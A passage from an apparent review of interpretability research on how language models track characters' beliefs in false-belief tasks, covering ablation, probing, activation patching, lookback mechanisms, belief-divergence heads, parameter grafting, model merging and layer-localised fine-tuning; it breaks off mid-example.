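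Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each block tends to reverse part of what the previous block wrote. When they changed the strength of one block's output, the next block adjusted its correction. Removing part of a block would then leave the next one with less to reverse, which may explain some self-repair. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-2 lacks this pattern but has some of the best-documented backup heads.

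The work of Ahmad and colleagues gives another reason to be wary of setting components to zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so its neutral value is 2. Zero is lower than its usual value for a false statement, so setting it to zero pushes the model towards "false" every time. Accuracy would tend to fall on true statements and might rise on false ones. Setting the neuron to its average over a balanced set of statements avoids this, though it doesn't prevent self-repair.

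When other heads compensate for the ablated ones (self-repair), a small drop in performance correctly shows that removing those heads won't delete the ability, but it understates how much the intact model uses them. Self-repair is also evidence against the idea that an ability sits in one compact place, since other heads can do the same job. Large drops are less affected by self-repair, but they can also mislead, because removing a head may disrupt later components that depend on its output.

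The small losses in accuracy after silencing units or neurons selected for theory of mind may therefore partly reflect self-repair. To check, researchers could remove the selected parts again while holding later components at the values they had in the intact model. If accuracy then fell much further, the model was using those parts.

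## Tracing how a model answers a false-belief question

Removing an attention head can show that a model needs it to predict where Sally will look, but not what the head does. To find that out, researchers trace how the model processes the question. They look for where information about a character's belief appears in the activations, change it there, and check whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts.

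### Reading beliefs from activations

The early studies used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement in it is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained one on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement that the pitcher contains almond milk, or that it contains oat milk, and recorded the head's output *x* at the last token. The probe then computed

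*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are fitted numbers and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Some probes had to predict whether the statement was true, and others whether Noor believed it.

A linear probe could detect whether the statement was true from many heads. It could detect whether Noor believed the statement with more than 80% accuracy from only a small group of heads in the middle blocks, and with most heads it did no better than guessing. The pitcher contains almond milk in both versions, so the truth depends only on which statement the researchers added. Belief is harder to detect because it depends on both the statement and whether Noor saw the swap, and neither helps without the other. A linear probe can detect the belief only if the model has already combined them.

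In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) probed the residual streams of 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, a probe correctly classified the statement as true or false 95% of the time. Such a small model probably doesn't follow the story. Noor's story mentions oat milk three times and almond milk once, so a probe might only need to detect which milk is mentioned more often. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% accuracy in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Training the smaller models to follow instructions raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

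When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so the probes had not simply memorised the examples. But putting ten random tokens before the statement, or adding a statement from an unrelated story, made the belief probes less accurate, while the truth probes stayed accurate. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also decode beliefs from the attention heads of models that process video.

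### Why a model may not use a belief that a probe can read

The probe computes a weighted sum that the researcher fitted. It is not part of the model, and the model's later blocks may not compute the same sum. To test whether the model uses the information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes along the directions those probes had found. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of two models answered correctly, and the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right.

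| Direction of the push | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

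Pushing towards what the character believes did little more than a random push, although the probes could decode that belief well. The last direction, from a probe trained on truth and belief together, nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got completely right. In DeepSeek, it raised false-belief accuracy by 27 points but raised the share of stories with both versions right by only one point. It seems to have mostly made DeepSeek choose the outdated answer more often, whether or not the character had seen the change.

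Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give a clearer case of readable but unused information in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They used texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe could distinguish perfectly between colours from the sentence about belief and colours from the one about reality. The researchers also looked for the part of the activation at these words that controls the answer. When they copied this part over from another text, the answer changed to that text's colour. A part they found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, at 87% to 95% of full strength in three models. So the part that controls the answer carries the colour but doesn't separate belief from reality, even though a probe can read that difference at the same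 word.

Improving a model's answers by changing its activations doesn't prove that the intact model uses the information either. Bortoletto and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between good and bad completions of belief stories, and added this average while the model was answering. On questions that ask what a character believes, given what the character does, this raised the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right from 31% to 87%. But the change may have given the model a new way to reach the right answer, as a successful edit to a fact may.

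### Matching tags

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps a model takes from a story to an answer. In their example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains and ends with "Answer:".

As the model reads, it tags each character, object and drink by its order among others of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each tagged as first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as second. Attention heads copy Carla's tag and the cup's tag to the word "coffee", which also holds the coffee's own tag. The model has not yet read the question, so it is useful to store which character and object each drink goes with.

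When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their tags to the final colon, where they form a query. This query matches the key at "coffee" because that word holds copies of the same two tags. The heads then retrieve the coffee's tag, "second drink". In later blocks, that tag forms another query, which matches "coffee" again, and this time the heads retrieve the word itself. Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. They found the following timings in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 blocks.

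| What the activations hold | Where in the text | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The tags of the character and the object | "Carla" and "cup" | 20–34 |
| Copies of those tags, next to the drink's tag | "coffee" | 33–38 |
| The drink's tag | the final colon | 34–52 |
| The word "coffee" | the final colon | from 56 |

The best evidence for tags comes from a patching experiment in which the model gave an answer that was wrong for both stories. In the source story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues patched the activation at the final colon of this story into the original story. When they patched it after block 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation must already have held the word. When they patched it between blocks 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". This makes sense if the patched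 activation held only the tag "first drink", which refers to tea in the source story and beer in the original.

They tested the earlier matching step by replacing the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those from a version of the story that had the same two sentences in the opposite order. The words were the same but their tags were different, and the model answered "beer" instead of "coffee". In an earlier preprint, Prakash and colleagues traced this effect to a subspace of 14 dimensions, out of the thousands in the residual stream. The subspace is small, but its size doesn't show how many weights the model needs to write and match the tags.

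### When one character can see another

Bob handled only the bottle, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model handles this with another lookback. It forms a tag at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there and passes another to the words of the question. By matching the two copies, the model retrieves information about Carla, probably her ordering tag, which lets it look up her drink when the question is about Bob. The researchers say that they can't tell from two-character stories exactly what the lookback retrieves.

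Their patching experiments do support the matching step. They used pairs of stories that differ in whether one character can see the other. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer only between blocks 10 and 23, and patching the question changed it only after block 31. Between blocks 23 and 31, neither patch changed the answer alone, but patching both together did. We would expect this if two copies of a tag have to match, because replacing only one creates a mismatch.

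The same steps appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models answered at least 88% of the questions correctly, with and without visibility, and the patching experiments used only stories the model had answered correctly. Many smaller models can't do the task. Llama-3-8B, the main example for the claim about 0.001% of weights, got 30% right without visibility and 12% with it, so these experiments can't explain what happened when researchers altered its weights.

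Two further tests show how far the mechanism extends. In stories with three characters, all three models could still answer when nobody could see anybody else, but none could do so consistently once the story specified who could see whom. The other test used BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor and the milk. The model seemed to follow the same steps in similar blocks, but the information was in different subspaces. Intervening on the subspace found with the restaurant stories would therefore probably miss belief tracking in Noor's story.

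It is also doubtful how much of this is about beliefs. The tags for Carla, the cup and the coffee would work just as well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?" The prompt even states the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. Nobody in the restaurant stories is ever mistaken. Each container is filled only once, so Bob may not know what is in the cup, but he never has an outdated belief about it. The mechanism explains how a model can keep track of who knows what, but a false-belief task also requires the model to choose between an old location and a new one.

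### Changing the belief, the answer or both

Sahin and colleagues studied that choice using the stories about Alice and the taco truck and similar ones about a friend's hair colour and a library book. Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 blocks with 40 heads each. They call a belief diverged if the world has changed but the belief hasn't. They patched each head between pairs of prompts to try to separate the heads that carry information about divergence from those that carry the answer.

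The table shows three kinds of story pair. In each target story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice watches, so the model should answer Juniper Lane. If a head carries the property that changes between the stories, patching it should push the answer towards Elm Avenue.

| What changes | Source story | Answer to the source story |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Truck goes from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, and Alice misses it | Juniper Lane |
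| Answer | Truck goes from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, and Alice watches | Elm Avenue |
| Both | Truck goes from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and Alice misses it | Elm Avenue |

Each head's score was the shift in logits towards the predicted answer. For Qwen, Sahin and colleagues averaged this score over at least 129 pairs for each combination of story, condition and direction, including pairs in which the diverged story was the target.

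The same design works without any people. The photograph pairs vary whether the photographer takes the picture before or after the truck moves. The code pairs depend on how Python handles lists:

| Program | Value of b[1] |
|---|---|
| a = ['D', 'R', '8']; b = a.copy(); a[1] = 'S' | 'R' |
| a = ['D', 'R', '8']; b = a; a[1] = 'S' | 'S' |

The first program makes a separate copy of the list. The copy keeps its old value when the original changes, much as Alice keeps her old belief when she misses the move. In the second program, *b* is another name for *a*, so it changes too.

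### Two groups of heads

In Qwen, patching 49 of the 1,920 heads reliably changed the answer when the prompts differed only in whether Alice's belief diverged from reality, and patching 34 did so when they differed only in the answer. Most of the important divergence heads are in blocks 29 to 35, and the important answer heads, which Sahin and colleagues call retrieval heads, are in blocks 36 to 46. Five heads are in both groups. Across all heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21.

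The effects of the two groups also appear to be additive. The sum of a head's divergence and answer scores predicted its score when both properties changed, with a correlation of 0.98 across heads, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Gemma-2-27B-it, the sum predicted this score equally well, and the divergence heads again came before the retrieval heads.

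The divergence scores were similar for all three kinds of material, with correlations of 0.76 between belief and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.87 between belief and code (0.90 if negative scores are set to zero). It is surprising that belief resembles code more than photographs, since the photograph stories have the same plot as the belief stories. The retrieval heads also seem to be general. Their scores for belief had a correlation of 0.91 with their scores for plain stories in which an object moves and the question is where it is now.

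### Using photographs to change answers about beliefs

Even with similar scores, a head might carry information about beliefs in one kind of text and about photographs in another. To test this, Sahin and colleagues pushed 22 belief-divergence heads, just over 1% of the total, towards the wrong answer. They calculated the directions for these pushes separately from belief, photograph and code prompts, then tried each set on all three kinds of question.

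On belief questions, the push taken from photograph stories shifted the balance between the two answers by 23.2 logits more than a random push did. The shift beyond random was 20.9 logits for the push from belief stories and 15.6 for the push from code. The next table gives each shift as a percentage of the shift from the task's own push.

| Questions about | Push from belief | Push from photographs | Push from code |
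|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The top row is the best evidence that the model uses a general signal to answer belief questions. A direction calculated from stories about cameras changed answers about Alice slightly more than the belief direction, which was calculated from stories about Alice. The belief direction had an advantage, because Sahin and colleagues tested it on the same prompts they used to calculate it.

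The other rows show much weaker transfer, so the three signals can't be identical. The transfer may be weaker partly because the researchers chose the heads using belief stories, and other heads may matter more for photographs and code. They also rescaled each push to the normal size for the task they were testing, so the table compares the directions of the signals. It doesn't show whether a photograph story would naturally produce a signal strong enough to change a belief answer.

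### How the signal affects the answer

Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal works as a pointer, determining whether the retrieval heads attend to the old location or the new one. In false-belief stories, the retrieval heads in the last few blocks gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the new one. Subtracting four times the average difference between false- and true-belief stories from the residual stream just before these heads made them attend more to the new location. Adding it in true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

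The effect on the model's actual answers was smaller. Adding the signal in true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 93% to 64%, whereas a random push of the same size lowered it to 86%. Subtracting the signal in false-belief stories lowered accuracy only from 97% to 94%, about as much as a random push did, although the logit difference between the answers shifted by 13.5. Some retrieval heads come before the point where the researchers intervened, so they may already have retrieved the old location.

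To measure how much of the shift goes through attention, Sahin and colleagues restored the retrieval heads' original queries while leaving the push in place. This undid 58% of the shift in true-belief stories and 21% in false-belief stories. Restoring other heads' queries undid 7% and 5%. Redirected attention therefore explains part of the effect, but the signal must also reach the answer in other ways.

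The signal could also reflect the answer's position in the text. In all the belief stories, the outdated answer is the first location mentioned and the current one is the second, so heads that carry only "answer with the first location" would look exactly like divergence heads. To separate the two possibilities in code, the researchers added comments to the programs so that the right answer was at the same position whether *b* was a copy or not. Patching the heads still had 89% to 99% of its usual effect. This makes position an unlikely explanation for the code results, and probably for the belief results too, because heads selected with belief stories kept most of their effect in this test. But nobody has run the same control on the stories.

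The code experiments also suggest that the signal is fairly coarse. If a program copies a list and then changes only the first item of the original, both lists still have the same second item. But even when the question was about an unchanged item, the divergence heads' outputs differed depending on whether the program had copied the list or just given it a second name. The outputs seem to indicate that the copy as a whole is out of date, not that the requested value is. In a story, the equivalent would be a signal that Alice has missed something, without any information about what she missed.

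### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

Steele and colleagues found a comparable switch with a different method. In the text about Anna and the cup, the model normally completes "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers took a second text, about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour, and copied a small part of its activation into the last token of "The cup is". The model then always answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and never the colour from the second text. So the copied part made the model answer according to the belief without specifying a colour.

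They also tested whether the intact model depends on this part, which they call a router. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero. Removing a similar router for questions about reality lowered accuracy on those questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The two routers are largely separate, since neither could substitute well for the other. Taken alone, these results look like evidence for a compact mechanism specific to beliefs.

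But this comparison covers only belief and reality, and stories can depart from reality in other ways. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tests sentences about paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations as well as beliefs. The researchers found a subspace that controls the answer for one kind of context and applied it to the others. They scored the transfer on a scale where 0 means the subspace worked no better than a random one and 1 means it worked as well as it did on the original kind. Three models of about 3 billion parameters averaged 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. The results for belief were similar to those for the other contexts, so a belief router may be one use of a more general switch between what is real and what is only said, pictured or remembered.

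This agrees with Sahin and colleagues' results, but the task is easier because the texts state what Anna believes, so the model doesn't have to work it out from what she saw. Models of this size are also poor at working it out. In the first paper, the 3-billion-parameter models couldn't reliably answer when the belief depended on what a character had seen, whereas the 7-billion-parameter models could.

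### Compact machinery that isn't about minds

The comparison with photographs and code is fairly strong evidence that the divergence heads aren't specialised for beliefs. If they were, a signal from photographs shouldn't change answers about Alice, and a signal from Python certainly shouldn't, but both do. The part of the process that Sahin and colleagues found is still compact, in that a few per cent of the heads have most of the measurable effect.

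Trying to remove theory of mind from a model by removing the divergence heads might lower its scores on false-belief tasks, but it would probably also make the model worse at reading programs and at following any story in which a record goes out of date. Sahin and colleagues patched and pushed the heads but did not report removing them, so the amount of damage is unknown. Self-repair could make the damage smaller than their results suggest.

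The model may still be reasoning about Alice's belief. A person who uses ordinary arithmetic to split a restaurant bill is still reasoning about money. Similarly, a general mechanism for outdated records can be part of a real ability to reason about beliefs, provided the model applies it to the right person for the right reasons. The results are evidence against separate machinery for beliefs, but they leave open whether the model has theory of mind.

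### What the experiments could have missed

Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may have missed belief-specific computations. One possible reason is that they patched heads only at the final token of the prompt, by which point the model may already have computed whether Alice knows about the move. The clues differ by task: Alice is out of sight, the photographer has already taken the picture, or the program calls a copy function. Some part of the model has to convert each clue into the shared signal, and the part that handles what people can see might well be specialised.

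The visibility lookback is a candidate, since it starts at the sentence about who can see whom, long before the final token. But it might also track what a camera can see. Prakash and colleagues' method could test this with a story in which a security camera covers one part of the restaurant, followed by a question about what the recording shows. If the same patches change the answers about both the camera and Bob, this step is general too.

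Sahin and colleagues' results are also compatible with some heads being specific to belief. The belief and photograph scores correlate at 0.76, so they share about 58% of their variance. In Qwen, 49 heads passed the statistical test for belief and only 19 for photographs, so at least 30 passed for belief alone. This is weak evidence, because the threshold was higher for photographs, and in Gemma more heads passed for photographs (47) than for belief (38). Nobody has patched or removed the heads that passed only for belief to see what they do.

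The stories are also too simple to require much of what people mean by theory of mind. Each has one relevant belief, one change and two possible answers. A model could solve them with a signal that means "use the old location", without recording whose belief is out of date. This signal would fail if Alice missed the move and Carol saw it, or if Alice later heard a false report about the truck. Nested beliefs might need additional mechanisms. In one 14-billion-parameter model, Steele and colleagues found a separate router for what one character thinks another believes. But they report in a companion paper that new routers also appear when a text combines other kinds of context, so this router may not be specific to reasoning about minds.

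Some behavioural evidence suggests that models mix up whose belief is whose. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested the Olmo2 and Pythia models at several stages of training. The models generally learned to track the situation in a story before they could answer false-belief questions about it, which fits the idea that belief reasoning builds on more general abilities. But when asked about the character who had moved the object, and so always knew where it was, the 13-billion-parameter Olmo2 model still gave answers that depended on what the other character knew. The word "thinks" in the question also made false-belief answers more likely, even when the character's belief was true.

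A signal that isn't tied to a particular character could produce both mistakes. To test this, researchers could write stories in which Alice and Bob have different outdated beliefs about the same truck, then patch the heads while the model answers a question about one of the two characters. If the model has a separate signal for each person, researchers should be able to change its answer about Alice without changing its answer about Bob.

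## Moving and retraining parameters

Removal and tracing both start from a model that already has the ability. To test whether a small set of parameters is enough to produce it, an experimenter can copy those parameters into a model without it, or train only those parameters. Copying requires two models with a common ancestor, because a weight in one model has no counterpart in an unrelated one. The experiments described here cover text classification, mathematics, science, facts and rules. None of them moves or retrains parameters for belief reasoning, so they bear on it only by analogy.

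### Grafting a skill

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, and it can change every weight. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how few of those changes a model needs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model of about 100 million parameters that fills in blanks, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Then they built a third model from the weights before and after:

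*θ*_graft = *γ* ⊙ *θ*_tuned + (1 − *γ*) ⊙ *θ*_pretrained

Here *γ* is a mask with a 1 or a 0 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the graft has 0.34 where the mask is 1 and 0.30 where it is 0. The grafted model gets no further training.

To choose the mask, the researchers started with the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the selection by gradient descent until the grafted model did well on the task. Without this adjustment, small grafts performed much worse.

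Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01%, were enough to keep most of the skill. With the larger of two training sets, average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences. Panigrahi and colleagues report that the graft kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy, but this measure is generous because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On QNLI, a two-choice test of whether a sentence answers a question, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, so the graft kept 96% of the accuracy but 91% of the margin over guessing.

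The grafts were also fairly specific. After training one model on eight tasks together, the researchers found a graft for each task, with barely any overlap between them. Most grafts helped only with their own task and closely related ones, such as another sentiment test for a sentiment graft. The QNLI graft also helped the model decide whether two questions mean the same thing, perhaps because both tasks contain questions.

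### Why a small change is not a small ability

These 8,500 weights are sufficient for the task only when added to a pretrained model that can already read English. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of to their pretrained values, the model could not do the task, even with a mask that kept 90% of the weights.

A graft locates the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. If the pretrained model can already tell praise from complaint, fine-tuning may only have to teach it which label to give each, and that could require changing few weights. For an ability learned in pretraining, the earlier model is a set of random numbers, so the difference includes everything the model has learned and doesn't isolate that ability. The theory of mind claim is about such an ability, so a tiny graft for sentiment is weak support for it.

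Even for the same task, whether a small graft exists also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. The results above used plain gradient descent. When the researchers fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimiser that scales each weight's steps separately, no small graft performed well. Small grafts worked again once they added a penalty on how far the weights moved.

### Adding a tenth of the changes

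Researchers call the full list of changes that fine-tuning made a task vector:

*τ* = *θ*_tuned − *θ*_base

A graft adds the masked part of *τ* to the base model. Model merging adds task vectors from several fine-tuned models to one base, in the hope of combining their skills without more training.

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to find the part of a task vector that carries reasoning. Their donor model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They ranked its weights by the average size of the gradient on reasoning examples, then added the task vector's entries for either the highest- or the lowest-ranked weights to Qwen2.5-7B.

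Adding the tenth of the weights with the lowest gradients gave a score of 83.18 on GSM8K, while adding the tenth with the highest gradients made performance collapse. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is mainly in low-gradient weights.

The score of 83.18 is hard to interpret because their tables omit the score of the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. The donor scored 87.23, and a safety-tuned relative of the recipient scored 69.42. An intact Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.6 in the head-removal experiments of Bair and colleagues, but they used different testing software and possibly a different version of the model. If the recipient started near 82.6, the added changes barely affected its score, and the experiment shows only that they were harmless.

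Another result suggests that the recipient model started lower. When Yang and colleagues added a smaller share of the low-gradient changes, it scored 70.79. A smaller addition should change a model less, so the recipient may have started around 70 under their conditions and gained about 13 points.

Their full method gives better evidence that something useful transfers. It combines the reasoning changes in the lowest-gradient 5% of weights with another model's changes in the highest-gradient 5%, leaving out any weight in both sets. The next table shows the results when the other model was tuned for safety. AIME, a competition exam, is much harder than GSM8K.

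| Model family | GSM8K: safety-tuned | GSM8K: merged | GSM8K: donor | AIME: safety-tuned | AIME: merged | AIME: donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.7 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 20.0 | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.0 | 91.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 77.8 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |

On AIME, the merged models beat their safety-tuned parents by 13 to 33 points but stayed well below the donors. So a twentieth of the changes seems to account for a good part of the donor's advantage, though far from all of it. The result also depends on the other parent. On GSM8K, the same method gave 86.3 with the safety model but 73.8 with a medical one.

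It is less clear that the *low-gradient* changes are special, because the additive experiment did not include a random tenth of the changes for comparison. The closest comparison is DARE, a merging method that keeps a random part of each model's changes. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 0.53 on GSM8K. But DARE also enlarges the changes it keeps, here to three times their trained size, which could badly damage a model whichever weights were changed.

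### Moving selected channels

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, selected weights by activations instead of gradients. Their method, ACT, works on channels. A channel is one output coordinate of a weight matrix, together with the row of weights that computes it. The experimenter gives two related models the same text, measures how much each channel's activation differs between them, and moves only the rows with the largest differences:

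*θᵢ*(merged) = *θᵢ*(target) + *λ* (*θᵢ*(donor) − *θᵢ*(target)), for each selected channel *i*

The researchers transferred parameter values from a donor, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to a target, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is strong at mathematics but had become poor at science questions in languages such as Arabic and Korean. For each of nine languages, they selected the top 1% of channels on science questions. Together, these channels held 4.73% of the model's parameters. The researchers moved each of these parameters 40% of the way from the target's value to the donor's (*λ* = 0.4).

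Average science accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, while accuracy on mathematics in English and Chinese fell only from 88.2% to 87.4%. Three other merging methods reached 13.0% to 13.4% on science. But the science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and a model that scores 12.3% must often fail to give a usable answer. The transfer may have restored some of the ability to answer questions in these languages, but the results can't show that scientific reasoning moved, because the donor itself scored 25.5%, about the same as guessing.

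The selected channels also depend more on language than on subject. Mathematics and science shared 80.9% of their channels in Arabic and 67.6% in English, but mathematics in English and mathematics in Arabic shared only 25.3%. Two random selections would share 1%, so even 25.3% is well above chance. However, a channel specific to mathematics should appear in both languages.

In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues merged three versions of Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned for mathematics, science and code respectively. ACT averaged 41.8 across the three subjects, and adding the task vectors without selecting channels averaged 41.6, so the selection made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning had changed these models little, whereas Qwen's mathematics model came from a long second round of pretraining. If so, choosing the right weights matters most when the models'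 weights differ greatly.

### Training only some layers

Another way to test sufficiency is to freeze most of the model and see what the rest can learn. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did this in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* using LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each. They applied LoRA to all 32 layers (blocks) of Llama-3.1-8B, or to only eight early, middle or late ones.

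The models had to learn new words ("daxel" means bird), invented facts, rules of behaviour (ask for a recipient if an email request names none), causes and effects, and procedures whose steps must all be complete. The researchers tested whether a model had learned an item, could use it in new contexts, and refrained from using it where it didn't apply.

Training all layers adds four times as many parameters as training eight, so Ramnauth and Scassellati ran a control in which the eight-layer versions had matrices of four times the rank. The table shows accuracy in new contexts when the versions have roughly the same number of trained parameters.

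| What the model learned | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 76.4 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 53.3 |
| Facts | 82.9 | 18.9 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| Rules of behaviour | 92.9 | 82.9 | 92.7 | 85.3 |
| Causes and effects | 75.8 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Procedures | 64.4 | 44.4 | 60.9 | 50.9 |

The best eight layers to train differ by task, but spreading the same number of parameters over the whole model did at least as well every time. Training only some layers can look sufficient on an easier test. In the main experiment, models trained only in the early layers correctly answered 97.2% of direct questions about the new words, compared with 99.7% for models trained in all layers. On questions that used the words in new contexts, they answered only 40.6% correctly, compared with 84.9%. However, they were less likely to apply a new word where it didn't belong.

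A second control reduced the rank of the all-layer version instead. All layers still did much better than late layers on facts (86.0% against 65.1%), but early layers now did better than all layers on new words (64.2% against 52.9%). This reversal may be noise, because each figure averages only three runs, and early-layer models with the same rank and number of layers scored 40.6% in the main experiment.

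The pattern also varies between models. Late layers were better than early ones for learning facts in all five models tested. Early layers were better for learning words in four models, but in Qwen2.5-14B the late layers were ahead by 47.7 points. Differences between models explained 34% of the variation in these profiles, and the kind of learning explained 25%. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against reading the results as evidence of strict modules. The results show which layers can most easily be trained on something new, and these may not be the layers that store what the model learned earlier. For example, ROME works best in the middle layers, but invented facts were easier to learn in the late layers in this study.

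*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses both copying and freezing to study models that take images as well as text, before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning gains depend on changes in the middle and late layers. Copying those layers from the trained model into the earlier one raised reasoning scores in all three model families, by 1 to 4 points. But in one family, copying only the early third raised the score from 60 to 79, far above the fully trained model's 62. In the freezing experiment, reinforcement learning raised the reasoning score from 26 to 34 both when every layer was free to change and when the late third was frozen, so that gain did not require changes to the late layers.

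### Reinforcement learning changes a minority of weights

Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so the weights it changes are an obvious place to look for the ability. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after this training and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way over thousands of steps, 86.0% were unchanged. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

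Some weights are counted as "unchanged" partly because these models store numbers in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so a much smaller update is lost to rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated changes of up to 0.00001 as no change. Many of the "unchanged" weights may therefore have received updates too small to record.

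The researchers then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed. The resulting model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for training everything, and the two sets of final weights were almost identical. So the small updates to other weights were not needed. But they knew which weights to train only because they had already trained the whole model once. A different subset might also have learned the task. In OLMo-1B, for instance, Subramanian and colleagues found that training randomly chosen weights worked better than training the largest ones.

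The selection is partly stable. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance. But nearly every weight matrix in every layer changed to a similar degree, and the changes to each matrix had almost full rank, so a few simple patterns could not describe them. Even 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, which is 5,000 times the number in the theory of mind claim.

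Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the sparsity comes mainly from training on text the model already finds likely, which calls for little correction. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. Preference training, which they count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the examples were unlike the model's own output. So neither learning to reason nor reinforcement learning seems to be the source of the sparsity. On that account, the updates are sparse because the model was already close to the desired behaviour, and the unchanged weights still carry out most of the reasoning.

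### Weights that break a model and weights that carry a change

These results seem to contradict the removal studies. Wu and colleagues treated weights with large gradients as important for theory of mind, but Yang and colleagues ruined the recipient model by copying changes in such weights into it.

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose a model's lead for the right answer is

lead = 10*a* + 0.1 × (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*₁₀₀₀)

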